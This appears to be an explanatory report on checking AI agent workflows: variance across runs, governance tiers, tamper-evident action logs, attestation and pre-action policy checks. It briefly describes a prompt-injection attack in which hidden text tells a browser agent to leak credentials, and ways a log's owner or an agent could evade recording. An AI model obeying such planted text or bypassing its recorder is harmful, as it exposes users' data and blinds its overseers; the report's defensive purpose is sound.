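# How to build verification and validation for AI agent workflows that lack it

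## What it takes to check an agent workflow

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching a database, filling in a form or placing an order. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. An agent workflow is a multi-step task that one or more agents carry out using tools, online services or other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty is another organisation that the agent deals with, or that organisation's own agent. Checking a workflow means finding out what the agents did, whether the principal wanted it, and who is responsible if not.

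### The plan, act, observe loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans. The harness is the program around the model that turns its text into real actions and feeds the outcomes back as new text. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services, or to a memory. Together they plan, act and observe in a loop.

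An agent might have the job of buying server hardware. The model receives the request and a list of tools, then outputs a plan and a first action, such as a message asking a supplier for a quote. The harness sends the message. The supplier's answer goes back into the model's input, and the model produces a new plan that takes the price into account, which might be to accept, haggle or try another supplier. An agent differs from a simpler "LLM workflow" because nobody wrote this sequence beforehand. In an LLM workflow, a programmer fixes the steps and a large language model (LLM) only fills them in.

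A user of an agent workflow usually sees the request and the result, but little of what happens in between. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, a project page that the US standards agency NIST published in May 2026, is based on the premise that users need to see the reasoning, tool use and evidence behind each decision before they can be confident that a workflow ran correctly.

### Verification and validation

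Engineers divide checking into verification, which establishes whether the workflow did what its specification requires, and validation, which establishes whether the specification and the result are what the people concerned actually need. The software engineer Barry Boehm described these as building the product right and building the right product.

An invented case from Reid and colleagues shows how verification and validation can give different results. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference next week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes an accurate plain-text summary to a booking agent. The summary gives no departure airport or cabin class, so the booking agent assumes, as usual, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. The booking passes verification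 against the text of the request because it satisfies every word, but it fails validation completely.

Some researchers use "verification" differently. *Who Verifies the Agents?*, a workshop abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses it to mean the ability to tell whether a change to an agent is a genuine improvement. That helps developers evaluate their product, but a company that has just bought servers through an agent needs to check that particular purchase.

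### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A conventional software test gives a program a known input, compares the output with the right answer, and assumes the program will behave the same way next time. That assumption doesn't hold for agents, which can respond differently to the same input.

Two measures make the problem visible, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows earlier advice to report them side by side. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task; pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

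$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k.$$

An agent that gets a task right nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will get all five right only 59% of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for a company that lets an agent buy things every day, because the company needs every purchase to be right.

Real results are less uniform than the formula implies. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes repeated runs of one of Anthropic's Sonnet models on 87 tasks. Individual runs passed 19.3% of the time. The model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. A single run cannot show which of those 24 tasks the model passes consistently.

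An agent's average score can stay steady even when its results on particular jobs change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding-agent configuration through its benchmark five times, and the overall score had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. *AgentLens* used a mid-range model because it was inconsistent enough to expose variance, so half is not a typical rate for the best systems.

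An agent's results can vary widely between runs on the kind of office work that companies want to hand over. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the gap to small random differences at a decision point, such as how to read an ambiguous form field or whether to retry a failed step, that change the rest of the run. Two runs that reach the same result may also take different actions, so an auditor's approval of one run may not cover the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this variation complicates compliance auditing.

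Everyday language also makes an agent's work harder to check, as the Sydney booking shows. An agent often works from a chat message rather than the kind of purpose-written specification a conventional program has. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clarifying the task improved reliability, but agents could still behave inconsistently on well-specified tasks.

Agent workflows are also hard to check because they affect the outside world. A tester can reset a test database but can't undo a shipment that a supplier has already sent, and a deployer can't copy a supplier's agent into its own test environment to see how the two will interact. Reid and colleagues point out that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of the system's activities before anyone signs off, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have. They report that many agent projects never get past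 the experimental phase for this reason.

### A purchase that went wrong

A hypothetical example in the same Gradient Institute report combines these difficulties. A company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace, where it negotiates with suppliers' selling agents. Server maintenance interrupts the negotiation, which lasts several days. Partway through, the principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's identity and access management system, which records who may do what. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

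A test before deployment could easily have missed this. A trial negotiation that closes in minutes, under a limit that nobody touches, passes.

Suppose the company now disputes the purchase. Someone has to establish when the limit changed, when the agent last read it and when the purchase closed. An invoice can't settle this because it would look the same whether a manager lowered the limit before or after the purchase. So a checker needs a timestamped record of actions that includes the authority the agent was relying on at each step.

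The record alone does not show that anything was wrong. The purchase complied with the limit the agent had read, but not with the limit in force when the purchase closed. A checker therefore needs a current statement of intent to compare with the record. Even that would not have been enough for part of the negotiation, when the official limit of $20,000 was itself a mistake. Verification against that figure would have found nothing, and only the principal could see that it was wrong.

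The agent can't be relied on to check its own purchase. If asked whether it stayed within its limit, it would compare the price with the limit in its own context and report success. A person or another system with separate access to the current limit has to do the check. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before the final commitment, and that the marketplace add a cooling-off period in which the principal can step in.

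Even with all of that in place, the deal could still go through. The supplier would have set stock aside, and somebody would have to bear the cost. It might be the manager who entered the wrong figure, the team that set up the access system, or the supplier, who did nothing wrong. It can't be the agent, because no one can fine or dismiss it. The arrangement therefore needs to name who is answerable before a dispute starts. In the story, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

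Reid and colleagues organise their analysis around four governance practices: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. These largely overlap with the four needs above, but they describe what an organisation does, while the needs describe what a checker must have.

### How far one organisation can reach

The dispute process exists only because the marketplace has rules. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share, and the tier determines how much a deployer can check on its own.

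| Tier | Who sets the rules | What the deployer can check or control alone | What lies out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Logs of every step, an owner for each agent, tests of the whole system, shutdown and rollback | Little in principle, though readable model reasoning depends on the companies that train the models |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared framework | Logs and tests of its own agents, human approval of large commitments, trials against simulated counterparties | The counterparty's records and settings, a test of the real combined system, one-sided reversal of a deal, patterns across all participants |
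| Open environments | No common authority | Its own agent's tools, spending and choice of counterparties | Who stands behind an unknown counterparty, whether it is an AI at all, proof that it has no hidden capabilities |

The server purchase belongs in the middle row. If the agent had bought from another department of the same company, managers could have compared both logs and cancelled the order. If it had bought from a seller on the open internet, they might not have known whom to complain to. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who looked at Moltbook, a social network for agents, and could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

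A deployer's own decisions are supposed to determine the tier, but a company can also end up in a harder tier without deciding to. For example, when a customer sends an agent to call a customer-service system built for human callers, the system then includes an agent that the company does not govern.

Most companies are still at an early stage. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted by mid-2026 mainly used agents for internal work that staff or software could review, or for narrow customer-facing jobs, and they rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Automated purchasing is closer than these uses suggest. The company Pactum already runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, although people still negotiate for the suppliers.

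### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent depends on its developer for much of the evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that evidence is public. The researchers selected 30 products from 95 candidates. Each was general-purpose, could be used by anyone with little set-up, and had either a large audience or a major developer. Twelve were chat applications, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, using public sources up to 31 December 2025, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

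The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a published account of risks and tests that covers the agent and not just the model inside it. An agent's risky behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation, 135 were empty. Enterprise platforms had the highest share missing, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents at the frontier of autonomy, and only four of them disclose any safety evaluation of agentic behaviour.

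Records were patchy too. Ten agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which let websites confirm where they came from.

An empty field means that the researchers found nothing public, which they distinguish from confirmed absence. Some developers surely test more than they publish. Staufer and colleagues also left out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, and their data date from the end of 2025. The Index shows that most buyers could not find out from public documents whether these products were safe or tested, but it does not show that the products were unsafe or untested. Tests that only the developer can see do little to help a buyer decide whether to give an agent a purchasing budget.

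### Five proposals

Proposals for closing the gap differ mainly in what they would build first, and many authors support more than one.

- Record actions first, in logs that expose later tampering, since nobody can judge or assign blame for events that nobody can reconstruct.
- Write down what the principal wants and permits, and test each action against it before the action takes effect.
- Give the result to an independent checker, whether a program, another model or a person, and do not rely on the agent's own account of its success.
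- Bring in outside auditors, shared testing and legal duties, so that the deployer and the developer are not the only judges of their own systems.
- Limit agents to work that people can actually check, and withhold the authority to do the rest.

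## The case for recording actions first

Every other way of checking an agent depends on an account of what the agent did. A spending rule is little use if the manager can't find out what the agent spent and when. A server invoice alone doesn't give a checker enough detail. A court must establish what happened before deciding who bears the loss. Some researchers and engineers would therefore build the record first and everything else on top of it.

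Another reason to record actions first is that the records can't be created later. After a bad purchase, a company can still write the purchasing policy it should have had and judge the purchase by it, but it can't go back and record which limit the agent read on the second day of the negotiation. Running the agent again won't recover that information, because runs differ.

Agents are easier to follow than employees in one respect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail. It is harder to produce a record that someone outside the company has reason to believe, because whoever runs the computer can edit an ordinary log file.

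### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They defined visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how. They argued that tests before release could not provide this information because customers later fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools and change the program around it.

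They assessed three measures. The first is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's output, such as a header on a web request, that shows an agent sent it. The label can lead to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools and permissions and the people and companies behind it. For example, if a regulator heard that an agent was running financial scams, it could look up the identifier on the transactions and ask the deployer, the company running the agent, to investigate the agent or shut it down.

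Real-time monitoring software examines actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. It doesn't need to keep a record, just as a messaging app can delete abusive messages without storing conversations. But it catches only what a program can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a usage cap.

Activity logs help people investigate problems that are discovered later. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that finds and hires staff for a company over a long period. If the agent is biased, people may notice only after comparing many of its decisions, so the logs may have to be kept after the agent stops running. Both the deployer and the providers of the agent's tools can keep logs. The deployer can see how a tool's output changed the agent's next step, while the tool provider can see what the agent did to its service.

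Chan and colleagues made modest claims for these measures and did not recommend adopting them immediately. A person who downloads a model and runs it at home has no deployer to keep a log. Cloud companies could require one, but a handful of firms dominate that market, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring society. Chan and colleagues also accept that visibility is not enough, since people harmed by an agent may know what it did and still have no power to stop it.

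### Who writes the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) offer a more concrete but unfinished design in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They posted the first version in May 2026 and a second in September. The field names in its sample records are still placeholders, and the exact formats have yet to be defined.

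In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could be at fault. Under financial rules, companies are already expected to show who authorised a payment, but a typical log has an entry such as "payment executed" and nothing that connects it to the user's request.

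In the proposed design, each participant records its own part. The user's software records what the user asked for and approved. The agent records its actions and any work it hands to others. The service receiving the agent's request, such as the airline's booking system, records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent's log contains. Kühlewind and Birkholz sort the entries into four types, which would apply to the server purchase roughly as follows.

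| Record type | What it holds | Example from the server purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversation between agents | The manager's request, and any confirmation the agent sought |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The message that closed the deal |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what limits | The company's grant of authority to the procurement agent |
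| Authorisation transition | A change in permission, with the old state, the new state, the cause and the person responsible | The cut from $20,000 to $10,000 |

Authorisation transitions are the least familiar of these and, for this purchase, the most useful. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat permission as something that changes during a job. An auditor who reads the transitions in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. The entry for the closing message also includes the permission the agent relied on. By comparing that permission with the one in force at the time, the auditor can see that the agent closed the deal under a limit that no longer applied.

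### Linking the records

Records from several participants are only useful if an auditor can match them. Every record in the draft therefore has a trace identifier, which is the same for the whole job, and a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to it. In the draft's sample, a user makes a request (int-001). The agent creates a calendar entry (act-456, parent int-001), then authorises a second agent to send email (del-789, parent act-456). An auditor can follow the parent identifiers back from the email permission to the original request.

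Each entry also identifies the agent that acted, the user it acted for and the delegation chain between them. Agents send these identifiers with their requests, in HTTP headers or in the access tokens that services already check, so nobody has to match records centrally.

Programmers already debug large systems this way. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, stores each operation as a "span" with a start, an end and a pointer to the span that triggered it. Trace Context, a standard from the web consortium W3C, defines headers that carry span identifiers from one service to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose building on these headers by adding the information about identity, delegation and permission that the headers lack.

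Debugging traces have another weakness in a dispute. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that debugging tools are designed for a single cooperative party that writes the log, reads it and can change it. Their recorder separates the action the model proposed, the command that ran and what changed as a result, which a debugging log may not distinguish. It also stores the policy checks, any human approval, the documents the agent had read and the software versions. On simulated incidents, only about one in 77 entries returned by a plain text search for guardrail decisions was relevant, while a search on the recorder's structured fields returned only relevant entries.

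Designers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow for recording it where the model exposes it. The reasoning would help an investigator find out why the agent chose a business-class ticket, but it isn't needed to find out whether anyone approved the ticket.

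### Why the store should be separate

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the store of records to be separate from the agent. An agent's own log can help its developers, but a supplier in a dispute has no reason to accept it, because the agent or its operator could have rewritten it. In their design, an independent auditing service puts the entries into a common format, signs them with its own key and registers them with an outside log. They don't trust the agent at all and trust the store only in part, so they want the receiving service's records to corroborate the store's.

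The September version adds a simpler option, in which each agent runs its own store and sends its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that this requires more trust in each operator than an external store would. The new version also states that this kind of auditing is "inherently post-hoc", meaning that the auditor establishes what happened only after the fact. Using the records to block an action is outside the draft's scope.

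### Hash chains

The owner of a separate store could still alter it, but cryptography lets outsiders detect this. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

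In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the record at position $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash and $H$ is the hash function. Suppose entry 40 in the purchase log records when the agent read its limit, and someone later changes that time. The hash of the altered entry no longer matches the stored $h_{40}$. The person can replace $h_{40}$, but $h_{41}$ was computed from the old value, so they must also replace it and every later hash in the log. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

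Sealing records is an old technique. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a system that seals records of agent runs, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and claims novelty only for its combination of established tools.

Chains reliably expose simple tampering. Nakrani (2026) tested *AuditWeave*, a small open-source logging library, in 2,000 trials that each edited, moved, deleted or forged an entry, and the library detected every case. Nakrani notes that this follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works.

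A hash chain alone doesn't protect a log from someone who controls its storage. That person can alter an entry, recompute every later hash and end up with a chain that passes every check. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. The defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the log's owner can't change it, because an altered chain would end in a different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides outside the agent's machine which tool calls to allow, makes the latest hash available so that operators can place it in locked storage or a public log.

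### Merkle trees

A plain hash chain is awkward when a dispute concerns a single entry, because a checker has to work through every later entry to connect the disputed one to the latest hash. Those later entries may include confidential business with other suppliers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, until a single hash remains at the top, called the root. For four records a, b, c and d:

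$$h_{ab} = H(h_a, h_b), \qquad h_{cd} = H(h_c, h_d), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{ab}, h_{cd})$$

The owner can prove that record c is in the log without showing the checker a, b or d. The owner provides c, $h_d$ and $h_{ab}$. The checker hashes c, combines the result with $h_d$ to get $h_{cd}$, combines that with $h_{ab}$, and compares the answer with a root that the owner published earlier.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For 1,000,000 entries, $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a public system that logs the certificates websites use to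 prove their identity, already applies both techniques to billions of certificates.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine chains and trees. Their recorder chains individual events, builds a tree over each batch, and then chains the batches:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

$M_t$ is the root of the tree for batch $t$, the bars mean the two values are joined end to end, and $R_t$ is the value the company publishes. If someone removes an entire batch, the next published value will no longer match the one computed from the remaining batches.

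### Receipts from an outside log

The company could still show one root to the supplier and a different one to its auditor. Another organisation can prevent this by keeping a transparency log, a list that it can add to but not alter. When the company submits a signed record, or just its hash, the log returns a signed receipt that ties the record to a position in the list. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that nobody can then deny that the record existed with that content, and that every auditor who can read the log sees the same history. They suggest registering high-stakes records with several logs and comparing the logs, because a log operator might be dishonest or get hacked.

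A receipt shows when the log accepted a record, which may be long after the event. If a company writes up the server purchase three days late, it still gets a valid receipt. The sooner the company registers each record, the less time anyone has to revise it first.

Both sides also have to accept the organisation that runs the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, so that parties who never agreed on an intermediary can still check the record. They recommend this for a fairly narrow set of cases. For internal audits, they consider it enough to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a time-stamping service, which can be cheaper and simpler.

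### What attestation adds

A receipt contains no information about the software that produced the record. A company could remove an agent's spending check and still register the agent's records. Attestation addresses this with signed evidence about the software and settings in use when the record was produced.

The evidence usually starts with the processor. Some chips can isolate a program in encrypted memory and hash the software as it loads. They sign this hash, called a measurement, with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A verifier compares the measurement with the expected hash of the approved software and reports whether they match.

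TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to standardise such evidence for AI agents. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over its governance. The developer preview, *TRACE v0.1*, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. One signed file contains:

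- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights
- the type of processor and the measurement of the software
- a hash of the policy, its version, and whether the system was enforcing it
- the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the list of tool calls, and the number of calls, which is three
- the origin of the software build, the verifier's verdict and a link to a public registry

A bank could use this file to confirm that the payments agent was running approved software with version 1.2.0 of the policy switched on. To see what the three tool calls were, it would need the list itself, which it could then hash and compare with the hash in the file.

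The verifier checks which policy was running, not whether it was right, so a policy with the mistaken $20,000 limit would pass attestation as easily as the correct one. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one made by OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, who said that if TRACE were generally adopted, people could "prove what [AI agents] actually did" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

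Attestation is also much better established at start-up than at runtime. According to *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined". An attacker who takes over an agent after a clean start may therefore leave the start-up evidence intact. Many agents also call a model on someone else's servers. The deployer's processor can't measure weights it never loads, so the model's host would have to supply that part of the evidence.

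TRACE is young, and its developers warn that the format may still change. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of its software in ten weeks, but a download count doesn't show how many companies use it in live workflows.

### False and missing entries

An outsider who holds a genuine copy of a log's root hash or latest hash can detect any later change to the entries it covers, provided the hash function is sound. Attestation adds evidence of which software and settings produced those entries. Neither the hash nor the attestation shows that an entry was true when the agent or recorder wrote it, or that the log is complete.

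A bug could make the procurement agent's harness write "limit checked" before every payment, whether or not it checked. The hash chain would preserve any false entries along with the true ones. Nakrani states openly that the library assumes the recording was honest and protects it only from that point on. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar limit for their recorder. Once an attacker controls the machine, the recorder can still protect the older history, but it can't ensure that new entries are true.

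Missing entries are harder to spot. If a tool call never reaches the recorder, the next event takes the next number and the next hash, and the chain looks unbroken. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

A company can also have an intact record but fail to produce it. An auditor can't learn anything about the entries from a published root alone, and still needs the records, the proofs and any decryption keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that companies must agree separately on who will store this material and when they will hand it over.

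In *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, Li (2025) presents a vision and blueprint in which agents sign their actions and commit to their policies on a blockchain, which would shift trust from institutional oversight to "cryptographic traceability". A signature shows which key signed an entry, but the institution still has to find out whether the entry is true.

### Second records and independent recorders

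The best way to catch a false or missing entry is to check the log against a record kept by someone else. If the procurement agent's log omits an order, the marketplace's log should still have it. The agent's operator could hide the order only if both logs were wrong in the same way. Chan and colleagues observe that tool providers have their own reasons to keep such logs, since providers can use them to find and prevent abuse of their services.

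This works only where another party sees the action. A service can record the order it received, but not which documents the agent read before placing it or what the manager had asked for. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. Even honest companies need a way to join their records, which is a separate problem.

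An independent recorder avoids some of these problems by sitting between the agent and its tools. In *aiAuthZ*, the agent's own machine holds neither the keys nor the policy. A separate system decides whether to allow each tool call and adds every decision to a hash chain. An agent can bypass the recorder only if it has another way to reach the tool, such as a password left in a file or an open internet connection, and anything it does that way won't be recorded. A deployer that wants a complete log therefore has to close the other routes, which takes ordinary access control more than cryptography.

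Attestation helps here too, because it can show that the recorder was the approved version when it started. It can't reveal bugs in that version.

### What it costs

The cryptography adds little overhead. Nakrani measured 22.42 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 microseconds for a plain list. That is 93 times slower, but a single model call or document search typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Checking a full chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Small devices can also handle this kind of work. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 log entries a second with under 5 MB of memory, although its logs did not come from agents.

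Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their full system typically delayed each event by about 48 microseconds and added 512 bytes of storage per event. At that rate, 100,000 events would add about 51 MB. A company that wants to keep the hashed documents and tool outputs must also pay to store them.

Publishing a root on the blockchain after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about a quarter of a cent per root. That figure comes from a test network and simulated workloads, so live prices may differ. Publishing less often would save money but leave more of the recent entries unprotected. With batches of 100, an attacker who broke in just before a root was published could rewrite up to 99 entries, unless a copy existed elsewhere.

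Privacy is the more serious drawback. When an agent handles someone's shopping, email and travel, a full log of its actions is close to a log of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such logs for surveillance, and they suggest limiting how detailed the records are and how many any one party can see. Some business customers want no logs at all because they worry about their trade secrets, and cloud companies already offer them model access without logging.

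A company can solve part of the problem by registering a hash of the record with a public log and keeping the record itself private. But the registration still reveals that something happened at a certain time, as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out. And if the record is easy to guess, such as a price in round numbers, an outsider can hash each possibility and look for a match, unless the company added a secret random value to the record before hashing it.

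Encryption allows finer control. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. This protection depends on a cooperative audit, because all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key, and an auditor who obtains that key, by subpoena for instance, can read the whole batch.

*aiAuthZ* has a way to allow deletion while keeping a log that nobody can alter. The system erases the encrypted contents of old entries, keeps their hashes so the chain still passes its checks, and records the erasure. The company can still prove that it allowed or blocked a particular call, though nobody can read the contents any more.

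The identifiers that link records create a separate privacy problem. An auditor uses the trace identifier to follow a job across services, but those services could use it to profile the customer. Even without the records' contents, the identifier reveals roughly how large a workflow is and who took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier where the services don't need to match records. They would also let a company replace its internal delegation chain with an opaque code before sending a request outside the company. Only that company could decode it, so an outside auditor would need its cooperation to find out which agent or employee started the job.

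## The case for stating intent and checking each action against it

A complete and accurate log of the server purchase would show the company what went wrong, but only after the supplier had set the stock aside. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as emailing customer files to a stranger. Many designers would therefore write down what an agent is allowed to do before they let it start work. A program outside the model would then check each action against that statement before the action takes effect.

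In *Problem Statement*, an Internet-Draft that no IETF group has adopted, Yossif (2026) argues for stating intent and checking each action against it. The draft distinguishes between when a person authorises an agent and when the agent later acts without that person present. The agent's credentials then prove that someone gave it authority, but not that a particular order, with its supplier and price, falls within what the person allowed. In Yossif's view, a log can't solve this problem because it is "a record of what happened, not a gate". Having the person approve every action would defeat the purpose of delegating, since an agent may take thousands of actions on one authorisation.

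Putting a limit in the agent's prompt is the easiest way to state it, but it gives weak protection. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) explains that a model processes its instructions and the documents it reads in the same way, so a sentence hidden in a supplier's PDF can override what the manager wrote. That sentence can't influence a program that looks only at the proposed action. Rajagopalan and Rao recreated an attack that researchers had demonstrated on OpenAI's Atlas browser, in which hidden text contained instructions to leak login credentials. Their policy denied access to credential files, so the attempt failed regardless of how the model interpreted the text.

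### A policy as a condition on the run so far

A policy check needs the agent's history as well as its next action. A $6,000 order fits within a $10,000 limit, unless the agent has already placed another $6,000 order. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write a run up to step $i$ as a chain of states and actions:

$$\tau_i = s_0 \xrightarrow{a_0} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_1} \cdots \xrightarrow{a_{i-1}} s_i$$

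Each $s$ is the situation as the agent observes it, and each $a$ is an action. In its simplest form, a policy is a function that takes the run so far and the action the agent now proposes, and gives a verdict:

$$P(\tau_i, a_i) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{block}\}$$

For the server purchase, the action that matters is the commitment to buy from a supplier $v$ at a price $p$. A suitable rule has three clauses, and the check allows the purchase only if all three hold:

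$$\text{spent}(\tau_i) + p \le \text{limit}(\tau_i) \;\;\wedge\;\; v \in \text{Approved} \;\;\wedge\;\; \text{fresh}(\tau_i)$$

Here $\text{spent}$ is the total of the orders the agent has already placed, and $\text{limit}$ is the figure it most recently read from the company's access system. $\text{Approved}$ is the company's list of suppliers. The last clause, $\text{fresh}$, holds only if the agent read the limit in the step immediately before the commitment.

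Suppose the deal was worth $15,000 and the supplier was on the list. The agent had read a $20,000 limit at the start, but the manager had since cut it to $10,000.

| Clause | With the limit read at the start | After a new read at commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending within the limit | Holds: 15,000 ≤ 20,000 | Fails: 15,000 > 10,000 |
| Approved supplier | Holds | Holds |
| Limit read immediately before commitment | Fails | Holds |

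The freshness clause stops the purchase at the first attempt. Once the check makes the agent read the figure again, the spending clause keeps the purchase blocked. A rule with only the first two clauses would have allowed it, because the agent would have compared the price with its old figure.

The check has to get the limit and the supplier list from the company's systems, not from the agent. The manager could also change the limit again in the brief gap between the read and the purchase. The access system can prevent this by holding the limit fixed until the purchase completes or fails.

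AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check and a response. The freshness clause might look like this:

```
rule @stale_limit
trigger CommitPurchase
check
    !limit_read_just_before
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule pauses the agent and asks a person whenever the agent tries to buy without having just read the limit. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a preset action or send the model back to reconsider. A rule takes effect only when all its conditions are true, so the company would write the three clauses as three separate rules, each describing one way a purchase can go wrong. A programmer or a model also has to write the function behind a name such as "limit_read_just_before".

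### Checking the design before the run

Some faults are visible in a workflow's plan before any agent acts. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,642 agent runs that traced 44.2% of the problems to poor system design, such as ambiguous roles. The paper's checker treats a workflow as a diagram of connected blocks, each with a declared role, inputs and outputs, and applies twelve rules to it. One rule requires every strong action, such as banning a user, to pass through a single decision point. Another requires the information a block needs to have a source earlier in the diagram.

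Flandre and colleagues tested the checker on workflows for moderating social media accounts, reviewing Wikipedia edits and settling disputes between Wikipedia editors. They built 24 sound workflows and 24 with one to three planted faults, then made 168 variants that kept the logic but rearranged the diagram, for example by splitting one agent's job between two. The checker found every planted fault and raised no false alarms. They point out that they designed the faults to break their own rules, so the result confirms that the software applies the rules correctly. The test did not measure how many flaws in real workflows the rules would catch.

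For the server purchase, the checker could warn a designer who forgot to connect the spending limit to the buying step. But the procurement agent had read the limit days earlier, so its design would probably pass. The rules check whether information reaches a step, but not how old it is by then.

Commercial tools offer less than this. Flandre and colleagues compared ten agent platforms on three kinds of check before a run: whether the connections fit together, whether the agents' behaviour meets stated constraints, and whether the agents coordinate without getting stuck. No platform covered all three, and the comparison lists none for four of them.

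Writing out a design's steps in full also makes it checkable. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language, unrelated to AgentSpec, for writing out a workflow's steps, branches and loops, which a harness then runs in that order. A company could put "read the limit" directly before "place the order", and a manager who can't program could open the file and see that the limit is read first.

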